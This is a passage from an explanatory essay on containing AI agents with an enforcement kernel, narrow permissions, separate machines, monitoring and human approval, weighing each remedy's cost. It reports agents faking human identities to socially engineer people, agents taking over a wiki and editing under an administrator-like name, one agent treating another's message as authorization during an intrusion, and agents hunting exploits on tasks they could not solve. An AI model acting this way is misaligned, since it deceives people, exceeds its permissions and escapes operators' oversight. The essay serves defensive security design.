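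Agents have also posed as people. According to Moody (2026), agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people into giving access or help (social engineering). Separately, OpenAI agents that had taken over an old wiki made edits under a name that looked the same as an administrator's. Similar tricks could work against an enforcement kernel whose operator accepted requests by email or chat.

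Agents can also mistake another agent's message for permission. OpenAI reports that during the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent hesitated over an action because it was unauthorized. When another agent posted a message to go ahead, the first treated it as authorization and continued. A kernel can avoid this mistake by accepting approvals only through a channel that no agent can write to. The person approving should also see the kernel's description of the action, with the real address and file, because the agent's explanation may be wrong or misleading.

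These measures do not help a person who has stopped reading the requests. Docker's *17,600 Actions* argues that asking for approval of every action would defeat much of the purpose of using agents and eventually cause approval fatigue. A better use of people's attention is to let explicit rules decide routine actions and ask a person only about rare or irreversible ones. Someone has to decide in advance which actions are routine, and that decision becomes part of the policy.

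Keyholders are a smaller group and easier to protect, for example with threshold signing. But if all the signers rely on an agent to review a change, the extra signatures add little.

People also respond more slowly than agents. OpenAI has since written clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes the human part of the trusted computing base fail closed, though it also stops some legitimate work. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

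### What the remedies cost

Operators can respond to the objection in several ways, and each makes the agent less useful in a different respect.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it costs in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer interfaces | Leaves the agent less code to attack | Features such as a display, shared storage and immediate access to new packages |
| Separate machines | Keeps a flaw in one machine from exposing the kernel or other agents | Speed, money and easy cooperation between agents |
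| Narrower permissions | Limits the damage from an agent's mistakes and from stolen access | Tasks that the policy's author did not foresee |
| Faster repair | Shortens the time that a known flaw stays open | Interruptions, and less time to test each change |

Removing interfaces, even harmless-looking ones, reduces n, the number of flaws in the base that an agent can reach. Schneier quotes the tester's conclusion that running a virtual machine with a display gives an agent more to attack. For the coding agent, the developer could replace the registry connection with a read-only store of approved packages on a machine without internet access. The agent could not leave messages in the store if the read-only restriction held, and taking over the store would not by itself let the agent reach the internet. But the agent would have to wait for someone to add any new package it needed. The wait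 would hardly matter for an agent that maintains an old program, but it could keep an agent that compares new libraries from doing much of its work.

Separate machines protect the kernel from flaws in shared virtual machine software and from many hardware leaks. They protect it less when services such as OpenAI's registry are shared, so the services have to be separate too. That means running more copies and sharing fewer results.

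OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes, along with network controls meant to ensure that compromising one workload or service is not enough to reach the internet. The company describes the overall response, which also included pausing some training, as a significant cost and a delay to its research. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Narrower permissions help even after another defense has failed. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym's agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could contact but not whose reservations it could change. CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a particular person, action and resource, and requires that authority only shrink as one agent passes work to another. Passwords and access tokens can stay outside the sandbox, as they do in OpenShell.

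Permissions that are too narrow, however, make some tasks impossible, which may give an agent more reason to look for a way around the restrictions. In the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. This pattern may not hold for other tasks, since the evaluation specifically asked for exploits. Still, an agent should have a permitted way to stop and report that it cannot finish, and OpenAI is now training its models to do this.

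Training and prompts can also reduce how many attempts the kernel has to withstand. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation, and found that using the harness and prompt from its public product reduced this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The kernel still has to withstand the remaining attempts, but an undiscovered flaw is less dangerous if fewer agents look for one.

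Faster repair restricts the agent the least, because the agent keeps all its tools and permissions between updates, but it also offers the least protection against unknown flaws. Suppliers are already issuing patches in record numbers, and an operator who installs each one immediately has little time to check whether it changes how the kernel behaves.

Early detection gives maintainers more time. OpenAI concluded that its existing monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But the company had not been running the monitor on these evaluations.

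The coding agent could work under most of these restrictions with fairly little loss, because it needs only one folder and one source of packages. An assistant that handles a company's email, calendar and payments needs its connections to those services for most of its work, so its operator would have to rely more on narrow permissions and on people to approve unusual actions.
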